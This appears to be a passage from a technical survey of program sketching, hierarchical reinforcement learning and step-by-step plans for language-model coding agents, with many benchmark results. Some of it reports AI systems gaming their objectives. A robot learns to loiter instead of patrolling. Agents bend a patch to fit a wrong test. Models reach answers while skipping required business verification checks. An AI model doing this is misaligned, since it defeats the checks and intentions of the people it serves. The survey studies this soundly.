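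*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) extends this analysis to the decision problems of reinforcement learning. The agent has a single run, a trusted baseline policy with a known worst case, and advice from a learned policy that may be poor. At each step, the algorithm takes the action closest to the advised one that is within a certain distance of the baseline's action. If the advice consists only of actions, allowing a larger distance improves the result when the advice is good and worsens it when the advice is bad, and no setting of the algorithm avoids this trade-off.

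The trade-off nearly disappears if the advisor also supplies an estimate of each action's long-term cost. The algorithm can then compare these estimates with the costs it incurs and rely less on the advice when they differ. Over a long run, it does about as well as the better of the advice and the baseline. The proof requires that costs change smoothly and that the baseline recovers from small disturbances, conditions that a grid with deadly holes may not satisfy.

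An LTL formula is closer to the first kind of advice, since it recommends behaviour without predicting the resulting reward. An agent that gets the key and finds the door far away cannot tell whether the advice has failed. If the person added that the door should be about 30 moves from the key, the agent could check that prediction long before the episode ends.

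## Program sketches and partial programs

A program sketch fixes part of a program and lets the solver or learning algorithm fill in only the holes. This rules out most possible solutions, whereas advice that only guides exploration rules out none. If the right solution doesn't fit the fixed part of the sketch, the search can't find it. Whether anyone notices this failure depends on the specification, which separately defines what counts as correct.

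### Programs with holes

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes Sketch, a language for programmers who know the general form of a solution but not its details. The programmer writes `??` wherever a number is missing, and can also list expressions for the solver to choose from.

One example is a trick for finding the lowest 0 in a binary number. In 01010011 the lowest 0 is the third digit from the right, so the answer is 00000100. The programmer remembers only that the trick involves adding a constant to x, flipping the digits and combining two results, and writes

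~(x + ??) & (x + ??),

where ~ flips every digit and & keeps the 1s that two numbers share. In less than a second, the solver fills the holes with 0 and 1. We can check this by hand. Flipping 01010011 gives 10101100, adding 1 to it gives 01010100, and the only 1 they share is the third from the right. The programmer can then ask whether the same trick finds the lowest 1. It does, with −1 and 0 in the holes.

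In Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues' *Sketching with Partial Programs*, the programmer specifies what the program should do separately from the sketch, and the solver completes the sketch so that it behaves the same way as the specification. Here the specification is a slow, simple program that reads the digits one at a time. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, generalizes the idea. The specification is a logical formula, and a template from the user limits which programs the solver may consider.

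### A solver and a verifier

The solver must find hole values that make the program correct for every input. It usually can't try every input, since a single 128-bit number has more than 10³⁸ possible values. Solar-Lezama's method, *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), works with a short list of inputs instead:

1. The solver looks for hole values that give the right result on every input in the list, which starts with one random input.
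2. If no such values exist, the method reports that the sketch has no solution.
3. Otherwise, a verifier searches for an input on which the completed program fails.
4. If the verifier finds one, it adds this counterexample to the list, and the method returns to step 1. If it finds none, the program is finished.

AdvisoRL searches for a reward machine in a similar loop, but its counterexamples come from what the agent happens to encounter rather than from a verifier's search.

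The method works well when a few inputs cover all the awkward cases. Solar-Lezama used it to fill in 32,768 bits of lookup tables for AES, a standard encryption method. This took 655 rounds and about an hour, and the resulting program ran within 10% of the speed of a hand-optimised one. The method does badly when each input provides little information. In a sketch that adds two small numbers by looking up the sum in a table the solver must fill in, each input determines only one entry, so the solver needed as many rounds as there were inputs.

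The verifier's guarantee is also limited, because it checks only inputs up to a chosen size. For a fast multiplication algorithm, Solar-Lezama had to restrict the check to numbers with four digits of two bits each. For most of the integer problems, the verifier covered only the values from 0 to 8. The programs were correct for larger values too, but he could establish this only by reading them.

### Doubling a number

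Suppose the goal is to double x. The sketch is x × ??, and the specification requires the result to equal x + x for every x. The loop takes two rounds in *Theory*, a page of University of Washington course notes from 2026. This version starts with an empty list of inputs, so any number will do, and the solver proposes 0. The verifier finds that x = 1 gives 0 instead of 2. The solver then proposes 2, and the verifier finds no counterexample.

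Now suppose the programmer mistakenly writes x + ??. The solver again proposes 0, and the verifier again returns x = 1. The solver then proposes 1, and the verifier returns x = 2, where the program gives 3 instead of 4. No number h satisfies both 1 + h = 2 and 2 + h = 4, so the solver reports that the sketch has no solution.

The outcome is different if the programmer's whole specification is a single test, "1 gives 2":

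| Sketch | Specification: double every x | Specification: 1 gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x × ?? | x × 2 | x × 2 |
| x + ?? | no solution | x + 1 |

With the multiplication sketch, one test is enough to produce the right program, because the structure supplies what the test leaves out. With the addition sketch, the solver returns x + 1 and reports success, although this program turns 100 into 101 instead of 200. A weak test can therefore be enough when the structure is correct, but it cannot reveal that the structure is wrong. Adding the test "2 gives 4" would reveal the error here.

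A programmer who is unsure of the structure can write a looser sketch, at the cost of needing more tests. The table below counts the wrong programs that still pass when each hole can hold any whole number from −10 to 10:

| Sketch | After "1 gives 2" | After "2 gives 4" as well | After "3 gives 6" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ?? × x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ?? × x + ?? | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ?? × x² + ?? × x + ?? | 326 | 6 | 0 |

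All three sketches contain the right program, but only the first guarantees that a solver with a single test will return it.

The report "no solution" is useful, but it doesn't identify which line is wrong. Solar-Lezama describes a sketch for reversing a linked list, in which the programmer has to list the memory locations that the program may use. The programmer can easily leave out the empty location, and the solver may then be unable to complete the program. He notes that a partial program can be harder to debug than a complete one, since there is nothing to run. The University of Washington notes recommend widening the sketch in such cases.

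The programmer can also get the specification wrong. In the same notes, a first attempt at the doubling problem has the solver look for any c and x such that c × x = x + x. The solver returns c = 0 and x = 0, which satisfy the equation. The programmer wanted one c that works for every x, but the query didn't require that.

### Overfitting and the size of the grammar

Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, study the drawbacks of loose structure more formally. Their structure is a *grammar*, a set of rules for which expressions a program may contain. They define the *potential for overfitting* as the number of programs in the grammar that fit all the examples so far but violate the specification. The table above gives these counts for the doubling problem.

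They ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems with six grammars of increasing size. Each problem asks for a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds before a loop starts, stays true after every pass and is strong enough to prove a claim about the result. The smallest grammar can test only whether two values are equal. The next adds "greater than" and "less than", and the others add more and more arithmetic.

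With larger grammars, every tool failed on some problems that it had solved with smaller ones. For example, when Padhi and colleagues allowed multiplication by constants, the tool CVC4 failed on 21 problems that it could solve without that operation.

In a problem called fib_19, a loop counts x up from 0 to n. A second variable, y, starts at m and begins to rise once x has passed m. The tool has to find an invariant proving that y equals n at the end. These are the results for one tool, LoopInvGen:

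| Grammar | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| equality only | failed | failed |
| with greater than and less than | 19 | 0.32 |
| with addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 |
| with multiplication by constants | 57 | 2.48 |
| with multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 |
| full integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 |

The tool failed with the smallest grammar and was by far the fastest with the next smallest. With the largest grammar, it found the same invariant as with multiplication by constants, but it needed 31 more rounds. Along the way it proposed complicated conditions with terms such as x²y, which fitted the examples so far but were unlikely to hold in general.

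Overfitting explains only part of the slowdown. Padhi and colleagues compared pairs of successful LoopInvGen runs on the same problem, one with a smaller grammar and one with a larger. The run with the larger grammar was slower in 65% of the pairs. Among those slower pairs, the number of rounds rose in 27% and stayed the same in 67%. Where it stayed the same, the extra time came mainly from having more programs to search.

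The *no-free-lunch theorem* in the same work shows that no tool can avoid the problem entirely. For any number m of counterexamples, if the grammar can express enough different functions, every tool has some solvable problem that it cannot solve with at most m counterexamples. Another tool could solve that problem within that limit, but it would fail on a different solvable problem.

The proof counts possible histories. For example, there are 2³ = 8 functions with three possible inputs and two possible outputs. If one counterexample is allowed, the tool receives either none or one of 3 × 2 = 6 input-output pairs, which makes 7 histories. Padhi and colleagues assume that the tool always responds to the same history in the same way, so it can return at most 7 different functions. If the grammar includes all 8, there is at least one the tool can never return, and it fails on a problem whose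 answer is that function.

Two *overfitting theorems* concern wrong programs that fit the examples. If the grammar is large enough, there is a solvable problem for which every set of m examples is consistent with at least one wrong program. If one grammar contains another, the larger grammar's potential for overfitting is at least as high. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular useful problem is hard.

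Trying narrow structure first helps. Padhi and colleagues ran copies of each tool in parallel, one for each grammar up to the largest allowed, and took the first solution. The tools then failed less often, and larger grammars tended to reduce failures instead of adding to them. The researchers also built a version that alternates between grammars in a single process. It solved 117 problems from a 2018 competition in 429 seconds, while the original tool solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

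All of this assumes a verifier with the full specification, which rejects wrong programs, so each one only adds a round. Padhi and colleagues point out that their notion of overfitting doesn't apply when the specification is only a set of examples, because any program that fits the examples then counts as correct. That case is worse for the user, who may receive a program that fits the examples but doesn't do what they wanted.

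### Partial programs for learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent has a reward instead of a specification that a program passes or fails. If the structure is wrong, the agent still learns the best behaviour that the structure permits, which may be poor, and gets no message that the problem has no solution.

Parr and Russell (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, give the agent a set of simple machines that can call one another. A machine can take an action, call another machine, stop, or reach a *choice state*, where the designer has left the decision open. Their example is a maze with about 3,600 states. At each intersection, the top machine chooses a direction. A second machine then moves the agent along the corridor, and when it meets an obstacle it chooses between backing away and following the wall. Following the wall fails at obstacles that curve inwards,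 while backing away always works but can waste time, so the agent has to learn when to use each.

It learns only at the choice states. Between one choice and the next, the algorithm adds up the discounted reward R and multiplies the discounts together to get G. If the agent made choice a in the combined state w of maze and machine, and its next choice comes in state w′, the update is

Q(w, a) ← (1 − α) Q(w, a) + α (R + G max Q(w′, a′)),

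which is the Q-learning rule that AdvisoRL also uses, with a whole stretch of behaviour in place of a single move.

The agent with the machines reached a good policy after 270,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning needed 9,000,000 steps to reach one as good, and even after 20,000,000 it had not matched the first agent's final result.

Parr and Russell prove that learning converges to the best policy among those consistent with the machines, a property later called *hierarchical optimality*. This guarantee can be weak. For example, if a machine allows only moves to the right or down, and every route to the goal requires a step up, the agent never reaches the goal. The theorem still holds in this case because all the permitted policies earn nothing and are therefore equally good.

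*Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2000) makes such partial programs easier to write by adding parameters, memory and interrupts. In its example, a simulated robot delivers mail in a building, patrols four places where extra rewards sometimes appear, recharges its battery and cleans its camera. The partial program needs 9 machines, compared with 63 in Parr and Russell's language. Ordinary Q-learning would have to estimate 307,200 values for this task, compared with 15,800 with the partial program.

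Andre and Russell wrote the program assuming that the robot should patrol whenever there was no mail to deliver. But late deliveries were heavily penalized, so the robot earned more reward by waiting in the mail room. The program's Nav routine was supposed to take the robot to a given destination but left the choice of route open, and the learning agents learned to use it to stay where they were.

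The partial program let the robot earn more reward by loitering than it would have by patrolling. But someone reading the program would have expected the robot to patrol, because the patrol routine called Nav with a list of places to visit. The names in the program described the designers' intentions, but only the fixed parts constrained the robot. When Andre and Russell tightened the program to prevent loitering, the robot travelled to its destinations as intended and earned less reward.

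As with AdvisoRL, the conflict doesn't show whether the advice or the reward was wrong. If the designers also wanted someone to watch the corridors, the reward was incomplete. Andre and Russell suggest that designers examine what the agent has learned and adjust the program in response. In this case the unexpected behavior was easy to see because the robot wasn't moving.

### Named steps and fixed templates

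Some structural advice consists of little more than names. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) gives an agent a short list of subtasks for each task. In a crafting game, for example, the lists for two different objects might both begin with "get wood". The agent receives no definition of "get wood" and no reward for getting wood. The algorithm keeps one policy for each name, uses that policy in every task whose list contains the name, and trains it on the rewards for completing whole tasks.

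A name therefore gets its meaning from the tasks that share it. If "get wood" appears in many lists with different second steps, a policy that fetches wood is useful in all of them. If it appears in only one list, the agent could do the whole task under the first name, do nothing under the second, and still earn the full reward. A plan in a language model's prompt also names phases without defining them, but the model already associates meanings with the words.

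A list of steps can also be too rigid. *GALOIS* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns to open a box, take the key from it, open a door and walk to a goal. If someone leaves the key outside the box, a program that follows these steps in order will still open the box first. The sketch in *GALOIS* instead has holes for three decisions: which object to head for, which way to move and what to do on arrival. The agent learns logical rules for each decision from the reward, so the rule for choosing an object can depend on whether the key is already in reach.

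In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), a person fixes the form of the whole policy. The agent drives a simulated racing car, and its policy must be a short program that switches between standard controllers, each of which corrects the car according to how far it is from a target value. Searching for such a program directly is difficult, so Verma and colleagues first train a neural network to drive and then look for the program that imitates it most closely. The programs drove more smoothly than the networks and transferred better to new tracks.

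A person can audit such a program by reading it to see when the car will brake, which is hard to do with a neural network. But the template still has to be right. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* that imitation works only if the language is expressive enough to reproduce what the network does.

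### Sketches written by models

Models can now write the sketches too. In Nye, Hewitt and colleagues' *Learning to Infer Program Sketches* (2019), a neural network is given examples of a task, writes as much of the program as it can and leaves the rest to a search. In one of the paper's examples, the program should turn the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 into 2, 4, 6. An experienced programmer would see that the result is always part of the original list and write "filter the list by ??".

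This structure compensates for weak evidence, as the multiplication sketch did. A program that takes every second number also turns 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 into 2, 4, 6. The sketch excludes that mistake before the search begins, because a filter that tests only each number's value cannot, in general, select numbers by their position in a list. It still allows other mistakes, such as a filter that keeps only 2, 4 and 6.

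Nye and colleagues also train the network to choose how detailed a sketch should be. During training, they pick a random time limit for each program and teach the network to write the least detailed sketch that the search can complete within that limit. The network thus learns to write nearly complete programs for familiar tasks and looser sketches for unfamiliar ones.

*Guess & Sketch* (Lee, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2023) starts from a complete draft, which a language model produces by translating low-level code from one type of processor to another. The method makes a hole wherever the model has low confidence or the draft refers to something undefined. A solver then fills the holes so that each passage does the same as the matching passage of the original. The method translated 57.6% more test programs correctly than GPT-4 and 39.6% more than a hand-built translator.

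The original program is an unusually good specification because it defines the right behaviour completely. But the solver checks only passages with suspected errors, one at a time. When it can't fill a hole, the method keeps the model's first guess, so the result is no worse than the draft, but some of the finished code hasn't passed any check. The method also doesn't turn a mistake into a hole if the model made it with high confidence and it contains no undefined references.

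Gumin and colleagues' paper, from September 2026, applies sketching to characters in computer games. The designer supplies a simulator and a reward, and a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5) searches for a short program that controls the character. They call the method *agentic sketching*:

1. The coding agent writes a program with one hole, sets a limit on the size of the missing piece, and may list patterns to exclude.
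2. A separate search program generates every allowed expression up to that size.
3. It puts each expression in the hole, plays the game with the completed program and records the score.
4. It returns the best expressions of each size to the coding agent, which keeps the sketch, revises it or tries another.

One sketch reads, in words, "if your hands are empty, then go to the target if you are the attacker, and otherwise ??; if your hands are full, use what you are holding". The program reaches the hole, marked ??, only when the character's hands are empty and it isn't the attacker. The coding agent can therefore exclude expressions that test either condition again. Excluding such expressions improved the score in 8 of the 14 games and made no difference in the other 6.

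Gumin and colleagues gave each method 20 minutes per game. The scores below are averages relative to the search program working alone:

| Method | Average score | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| search alone | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| agentic sketching | 1.23 | 171,000 |

Agentic sketching beat the search in 12 games, tied in one and lost in one, a dodgeball game. The coding agent is good at proposing a program's overall structure but tests few programs, while the search tests many but can't reach large ones in the time available.

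Gumin and colleagues also trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, which took 140 minutes per game on average. Agentic sketching did better in 10 of the 14 games, but the networks had a higher average score, mainly because they scored several times as much in two games. In one of these, the character earns points by pressing a button, and programs in the language can't press it as quickly as the network could. The structure made the best policy impossible, as it can in Parr and Russell's mazes.

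A bad sketch does little harm in this system. The coding agent tried 150 sketches across the 14 games and could use the scores to decide which to abandon. But the scores can't reveal a bad reward. In one game, a mouse presses a button to make cheese appear, then collects it. The search found a program that circles the button until the map is full of cheese and only then starts to collect. Gumin and colleagues rightly present this strategy as effective and surprising, but a designer who had imagined a mouse running back and forth would need to change the reward or fix more of the program.

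The scores are also a limited test. A program's score is its worst result over 5 to 50 randomly generated levels, which is stricter than an average. But when a search tries 171,000 programs on as few as five levels, the highest-scoring program may partly fit those levels by chance, just as x + 1 fits "1 gives 2".

### Proof outlines

Mathematics has a much stronger test. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step. A person or model can outline a proof by stating the intermediate claims and leaving their proofs blank, but Lean does not accept the theorem until someone fills in the blanks.

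*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover trained in this way. A large language model breaks a theorem into intermediate claims and writes them as a Lean outline. A smaller model then searches for a proof of each claim, and the completed proofs become training data for the final prover. That prover solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, which includes many mathematics competition problems.

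A wrong outline wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem. Consider the theorem that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The steps of a good outline are that n² + n equals n(n + 1), that one of n and n + 1 must be even, and that the product is therefore even. The steps of a bad outline are that n² is even, that n is even, and that the sum of two even numbers is even. The last step is valid, but the first two are false for n = 3, so the prover can never prove them. If an outline's claims are true but don't imply the theorem, Lean rejects the final step.

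A prover may waste considerable time on a wrong outline, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that the outline is wrong. Solar-Lezama's solver, by contrast, has a finite set of hole values and can establish that none of them fits. If a prover has found no proof after an hour, its outline may contain a false claim, or a true one that takes another hour to prove. The prover can sometimes show that a claim is false by finding a counterexample, such as n = 3 above.

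Lean checks a proof of the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem someone meant. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who wants to prove that an account can never be overdrawn might write "deposits − withdrawals ≥ 0". If both amounts are natural numbers, that statement is true of every account, including overdrawn ones, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

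## Step-by-step plans for language-model agents

When a person puts a step-by-step plan in a language model's prompt, usually no program checks the steps, whereas Lean rejects an outline whose steps don't prove the theorem. The model reads the plan along with everything else in the prompt and then chooses what to do.

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a *scaffold*, a program that gives it a task, runs the commands it writes, adds the results to its *context* (the text the model receives as input) and prompts it for the next command. The 2024 paper *SWE-agent* describes a scaffold for repairing software, with a small set of simple commands for viewing, searching and editing files, checks against common mistakes, and short feedback after every command. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from GitHub,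 compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system.

SWE-agent's standard prompt includes a plan with four phases, and other popular scaffolds use similar ones:

- *Navigation* (N): find and read the relevant files.
- *Reproduction* (R): write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- *Patch* (P): edit the code to fix the bug.
- *Validation* (V): run the reproduction test again and write further tests of the fix.

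Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call this plan "only advisory", because the scaffold cannot enforce it. This distinguishes it from a shield or a sketch. Unlike AdvisoRL's advice, it also has no rule for when to drop it, and the model may abandon a good plan or keep following a bad one. The model chooses each action from its whole context, and the plan becomes a smaller part of that context as file contents and error messages accumulate.

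### Scoring compliance

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 *trajectories*, each a record of the steps an agent took on one task. They ran SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small under eight plan settings. They tested mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people have checked, and also used some issues from the harder SWE-bench Pro.

Their program assigns actions to phases and writes each trajectory as a string of letters. In one successful run, DeepSeek-R1 opened the faulty file, spent two steps reproducing the bug, edited the file, spent three steps testing the edit, edited the file again and reran the test. The program writes this run as N R R P V V V P V. The run complies fully with the plan because an agent may return to a phase.

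Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan and T the set of phases in the trajectory. The score has three components:

- coverage = |Φ ∩ T| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that appear at least once;
- order = L / |Φ|, where L is the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances are in the planned order;
- phase fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ T|, which falls when the agent adds a kind of action that is not in the plan.

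Overall compliance is their geometric mean, (coverage × order × phase fidelity)^(1/3).

In one failed run, the agent wrote tests (R) in steps 1 to 4, read the code (N) in steps 5 to 7, first edited it (P) in step 8 and first validated the edit (V) in step 10. The phases N, R, P and V, in that order, first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence we can pick from these numbers without rearranging them has three members (such as 1, 8, 10), so the order score is 3/4. The agent covered all four phases and added no others, so its overall score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

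In another failed run, the agent went straight from navigation to a patch and submitted it. Coverage and order are both 2/4, and overall compliance is about 0.63.

The score does not measure how well the agent carried out a phase, so a test that fails to reproduce the bug counts as much as one that reproduces it. An agent that follows the whole plan and also runs the repository's existing tests gets 0.93, only slightly more than the agent that began in the wrong place.

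### Eight plan settings

With the standard plan, the models resolved between 38% and 65% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Issues resolved | Mean compliance, resolved | Mean compliance, unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Compliance with the plan hardly differed between successful and failed runs, and for GPT-5 mini it was slightly higher in the failed runs. The difference was larger on hard issues, where GPT-5 mini's compliance averaged 0.83 in successful runs and 0.68 in failed ones, but few of the issues were hard. These comparisons also can't establish whether following the plan causes success, since an agent may follow it more closely when an issue is difficult.

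Changing the plan while keeping the issues the same is a better test. For three of the models, success changed as follows relative to the standard plan:

| Plan setting | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no plan | small drop | small drop | substantial drop |
| reproduction removed | notable drop | notable drop | drop |
| validation removed | large drop | smaller drop than without reproduction | slight drop |
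| existing tests added at the start and end | minimal drop | minimal drop | larger drop |
| summary of changes added at the end | little change | little change | little change |
| patch moved before reproduction | moderate drop | moderate drop | 191 resolved issues became 196 |
| standard plan repeated every five steps | improvement | improvement | improvement |

DeepSeek-R1 did much worse without a plan, and also when either phase was removed from the plan or either addition was made to it. This was partly because the model often wrote its commands as plain text that the scaffold could not run, which happened on 349 issues when the plan lacked reproduction and on 413 when it ended with a summary. Asking for a summary should not make bugs harder to fix, so the model was probably sensitive to small changes in its prompt.

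Chance also had a large effect. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, and all three runs gave the same result on 401 issues for GPT-5 mini, 323 for DeepSeek-V3, 308 for Devstral-small and 287 for DeepSeek-R1. The other 20% to 43% of issues, depending on the model, had mixed results under an identical plan, so DeepSeek-V3's gain of five issues is weak evidence of a real improvement.

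The main patterns also appeared when Liu and colleagues looked only at the stable issues. Doing so removes much but not all of the noise. An agent that resolves an issue 80% of the time has a 51% chance of resolving it three times in a row, which would make the issue count as stable.

Liu and colleagues report that reminders both improved success and reduced violations of the plan, but the compliance scores only weakly support the claim about violations. DeepSeek-V3's average scores rose by 0.02, Devstral-small's rose by 0.01 at most and GPT-5 mini's did not change. In DeepSeek-R1's failed runs, compliance fell from 0.72 to 0.42. If reminders do help, they may keep the agent's attention on the task in a way that a count of phases does not detect.

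### Missing steps and extra steps

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad, incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only reproduction. The models seem to have treated the omission as a reason not to reproduce the bug, which may be why incomplete plans do harm. A reader can reasonably take a list of three steps to be complete, whereas "b must occur" in an AdvisoRL automaton leaves the rest of the task open.

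The conclusion does not hold equally for every model. DeepSeek-V3 solved substantially fewer issues without a plan than with a complete one, but only slightly fewer when the plan lacked validation, so an incomplete plan was apparently better than none for that model.

Removing the bug-reproduction step from the plan also lowered success for models that usually skipped it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can improve an agent's reasoning even when the agent does not follow it properly. For GPT-5 mini, the averages are also consistent with a simpler explanation. The model reproduced bugs more often on harder issues, so the step may have helped on the few issues where the model used it.

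Adding a sensible step to the plan could also make a model do worse. Developers often run a project's existing tests before changing anything, and GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did this without being told to. DeepSeek-V3 did not, and it succeeded less often when the plan required it. Liu and colleagues think the long test output led the model to fix the test environment instead of finding the bug. The summary step came after the repair work and made little difference to the same model, so the position of an extra step probably matters as well as its content.

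Even the standard plan hurt performance on some issues. The four models together resolved 96 issues without it that they had failed to resolve with it, although only 31 of these remained after Liu and colleagues excluded the unstable ones. In the cases they inspected, the plan's advice to reproduce the bug was good, but the agent could not carry it out. It wrote an incorrect reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

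### Habits from training

Liu and colleagues propose that a plan works when it matches the habits a model acquired in training. They infer these habits from the runs without a plan. In most of those runs, Devstral-small still went through all four phases. GPT-5 mini went through most of the phases but often skipped reproduction, and the DeepSeek models mainly navigated and patched. The explanation fits the results for existing tests, which hurt the model that did not normally run them.

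This explanation fits the other results less well. The standard plan matched the DeepSeek models' habits least, yet their success fell the most when Liu and colleagues removed it. Removing the reproduction phase brought the plan closer to DeepSeek-V3's habits, but its success still fell. Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that a missing phase can hurt both a model that lacks the habit, because it cannot compensate, and a model that has learned to rely on the plan. Allowing both possibilities means the explanation could account for almost any drop. A stronger test would be to train copies of one model to have different habits and give them the same plans.

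Memorization is another possible explanation. A model that saw an issue's fix during training may not need to reproduce the bug, and an instruction to do so could get in the way. To test this, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, whose licensing restrictions make it less likely that models trained on its code. The models almost never solved many of its 266 Python issues, so the comparison used only the 31 that at least one model could resolve with the standard plan.

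Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro. The DeepSeek models spent most of their effort on navigation and patching and often did not reach validation. SWE-bench Pro is harder and less likely to be in the training data, so the drop could come from greater difficulty, less memorization, or both. Selecting issues that some model had resolved with the standard plan also biases any comparison of success rates in favour of that plan.

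*Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025) offers indirect support for matching plans to models. An agent tries to resolve an issue, condenses the attempt into a short plan, and tries again with the plan in its context. This raised several models' success rates on SWE-bench Verified. Such a plan probably suits the model's habits, but it also contains information about the particular bug, which a general list of phases does not. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines whether agents carry out the plans they write.

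### Right answers without the procedure

All eight settings had the same goal, to change the code so that it met the requirements in the issue, and differed only in the advice about how to do so. The number of issues resolved therefore measures competence, and compliance measures fidelity to a procedure, but neither directly measures goal fidelity.

The reordered plan put the patch before the reproduction test, but Devstral-small kept to the usual order. Its order score averaged 0.75 in successful runs, exactly what an agent gets for following N R P V when the plan is N P R V. Devstral-small disregarded an instruction, but a person who only wanted the bug fixed would have no reason to object.

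The procedure is sometimes part of the goal. A company that checks the identity of its business clients wants the checks done, even if an agent could guess the result correctly. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) studied procedures of this kind with four models, some newer than those in Liu and colleagues' study. They ran 15,475 trials in 13 areas of business, using tasks from *SOP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of business procedures written by experts.

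In one condition, the prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server released one step at a time and waited for the model to report before it released the next. Schabert and Peters counted a run as adherent if the model used at least half the expected tools, and an answer as *grounded* if it was correct and came from an adherent run:

| Model | Adherent runs, whole procedure | Adherent runs, step by step | Grounded answers, whole procedure | Grounded answers, step by step |
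|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% |

When models received the whole procedure for verifying businesses at once, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that skipped the prescribed checks. The share was 48% for Kimi K2.5, the strongest model. A test that scored only final answers would count all of these runs as successes. When the models received the procedure one step at a time, the share fell to between 0% and 8%.

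Schabert and Peters made the procedures clearer by specifying exact tools and decision thresholds and using words such as MUST and SHOULD. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy rose from 61% to 83%, but the share of its correct answers that were not grounded also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. The precise rules apparently let the model infer some answers without running the checks.

Giving a model one step at a time makes the advice closer to a constraint. It also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, and the three larger models gave fewer correct answers overall. Accuracy fell most on some branching procedures, where a model needs to look ahead. The adherence measure was also lenient. When Schabert and Peters required models to use every expected tool, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 did worse step by step than with the whole procedure.

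A model that sees only the current step cannot correct a mistake in the procedure. In a customer-service procedure, the rule for escalating a case came before the rule for marking it as resolved, so models escalated cases that were already resolved. In pilot runs, accuracy was 14 percentage points lower when models received one step at a time than when they received the whole procedure. The step records showed where the error arose, and after another agent reordered the rules, the gap shrank to 4 points.

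Written procedures also leave things out. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. Experienced staff know whether the company applies the rule to an expense of exactly $250, but an agent may need someone to tell it.

*CXBench* (2026) found a larger gap between outcomes and procedures in regulated customer service. Of 840 runs, 55.48% produced the right outcome but broke the process requirements, and only 13.8% satisfied both, so about four in five runs with the right outcome failed on procedure. Following a procedure doesn't guarantee a good decision, however. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), guidance improved how eight models gathered evidence but did not improve their decisions when the evidence contradicted first impressions.

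### Wrong and outdated guidance

Liu and colleagues' altered plans were all reasonable ways to repair software. In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested guidance that was wrong. Each task had a clear, fixed goal that the agent could always reach. The researchers left steps out of the guidance, inserted false details, made the wording vague, or changed the environment so that correct guidance became outdated.

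The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in two of their simulated worlds. In the first, the agent has to find its way through a village, and in the second it has to make a weapon and defeat an enemy:

| World and guidance | People | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini | Qwen-3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village, correct | 96 | 85 | 63 | 58 |
| Village, false details | 72 | 72 | 19 | 31 |
| Village, outdated | 78 | 65 | 24 | 31 |
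| Village, none | 44 | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| Game, correct | 61 | 70 | 46 | 69 |
| Game, false details | 44 | 12 | 16 | 26 |
| Game, outdated | 78 | 42 | 15 | 42 |
| Game, none | 33 | 16 | 10 | 8 |

Every model in the table did much worse with flawed guidance than with correct guidance. Flawed guidance was often still better than no guidance, but in some cases, such as GPT-4o mini in the village, it was worse. The human figures are rough because only five people took part.

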